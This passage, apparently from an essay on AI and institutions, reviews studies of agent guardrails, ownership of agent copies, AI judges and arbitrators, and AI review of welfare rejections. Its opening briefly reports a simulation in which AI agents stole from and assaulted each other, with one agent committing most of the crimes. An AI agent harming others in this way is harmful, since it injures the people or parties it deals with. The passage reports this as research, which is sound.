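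One early experiment suggests that rules designed for people may not carry over to AI agents. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) simulated a town in which agents could steal from and assault each other. Blocking harmful actions in advance prevented every crime, while punishing an offender had no visible effect on what it did next. A central host protected everyone only while it was honest. All the agents used Grok models, one agent committed most of the crimes, and the researchers had helped to design the system they tested. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that language models respond to penalties as Han's simulated agents did.

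Ownership and liability also need new rules, because copies of an agent can work in many places at once. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated 16 route-planning agents and an exact copy of each under three legal arrangements. In the first, every copy became an independent supplier and kept what it earned. Under a licence, the original agent owned the copy's skill and received the payment. Under succession, the copy inherited the original's obligations but not its money, and the two shared responsibility for some tasks. The agents completed the same 64 tasks in the same way and at the same times under all three, so the technical record alone could not show who owned the skill, who owed the work or who should be paid.

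That is a good reason to think more capable agents will still need rules made by someone else. However, no task failed in the simulation, so the question of whom a customer could sue never arose. Gurney and Morstatter say the simulation also shows nothing about which arrangement is more efficient or gives better incentives.

### Should AI take over some institutional functions?

The strongest case for handing institutions' functions to AI starts from the fact that institutions often perform them badly. In the earlier example, appeals helped only 80 of the 1,000 people whom the agency had wrongly rejected. An AI reviewer could reread every rejected file by the same standard. If it made fewer mistakes than the people it replaced, keeping them would mean accepting avoidable harm to preserve a procedure. Some political philosophers hold that institutions are legitimate to the extent that they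 produce just outcomes, and on that view a better decision-maker has a claim to decide.

There is some evidence for this from courts. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A military commander had been convicted of aiding war crimes. The researchers varied whether a precedent favoured upholding the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was meant to be legally irrelevant. The judges were swayed by sympathy and showed no significant tendency to follow the precedent, while GPT-4o did the reverse. When the precedent favoured upholding the conviction of a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, and only about 40% of the judges did. In a separate experiment on which jurisdiction's law applies to a case, AI models made no mistakes and judges made several kinds, according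 to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

The details of the war crimes result are less impressive. GPT-4o still upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of runs when the precedent favoured reversing it. Other models varied, and GPT-4.1 responded to the precedent in opposite ways depending on a setting that controls how random its answers are. An agency that bought such a system would have to choose that setting, and might change some claimants' results without knowing it.

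Posner and Saran also doubt that following rules more strictly makes a better judge. Law students had behaved much like GPT-4o in the same experiment, and few people would want students to replace judges. This is suggestive, but students could be right about one case and still lack the experience to run a court. The stronger point is that judges sometimes need to depart from a rule that produces bad results. The Dutch childcare benefits rule was such a rule, and an AI judge that followed precedent faithfully would have kept applying it even as it ruined families. Human judges also applied it until 2019, when they changed their minds.

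AI does better where the law sets one measurable goal. New York judges deciding on bail are supposed to consider only whether a defendant will return to court. Posner and Saran cite a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that an algorithm could reduce jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. But most legal decisions involve several goals. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and found that in practice AI advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

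Private arbitration has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that rely only on documents, with a human arbitrator reviewing each result (AAA-ICDR, 2025). It had issued no awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so there is no evidence yet about the quality of its decisions. A Canadian decision reported in Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too heavily on AI. It is unclear how anyone could detect such reliance in an award with no obvious errors.

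The argument from outcomes also requires someone independent to measure them. Rost observes that if only the AI system can tell whether the measure is a good one, nobody else can confirm its claim to authority. The welfare agency does not yet have this problem, because people can recheck a sample of its files. The problem is greater for a plan whose results will take thirty years to appear. Outcomes also cannot settle how much delay is worth accepting to avoid one wrongful rejection. Even a perfect record would not answer the argument from accountability. In his lecture at Chicago, Posner said of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

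Posner and Saran would let AI decide low-stakes disputes that call for mechanical rules, subject to review by human judges. The welfare agency could start more safely by letting AI reopen rejections but never issue them. Suppose it has rejected 10,000 applications, 1,000 of them wrongly. An AI reviewer that catches 70% of the wrong rejections and mistakenly questions 5% of the correct ones would send caseworkers 1,150 files, made up of 700 wrong rejections and 450 correct ones. If the caseworkers recognised every real error, 700 people would get their benefits, compared with 80 through appeals alone. The other 300 would be no worse off, as long as the agency did not use the AI review to justify abolishing their right to appeal.
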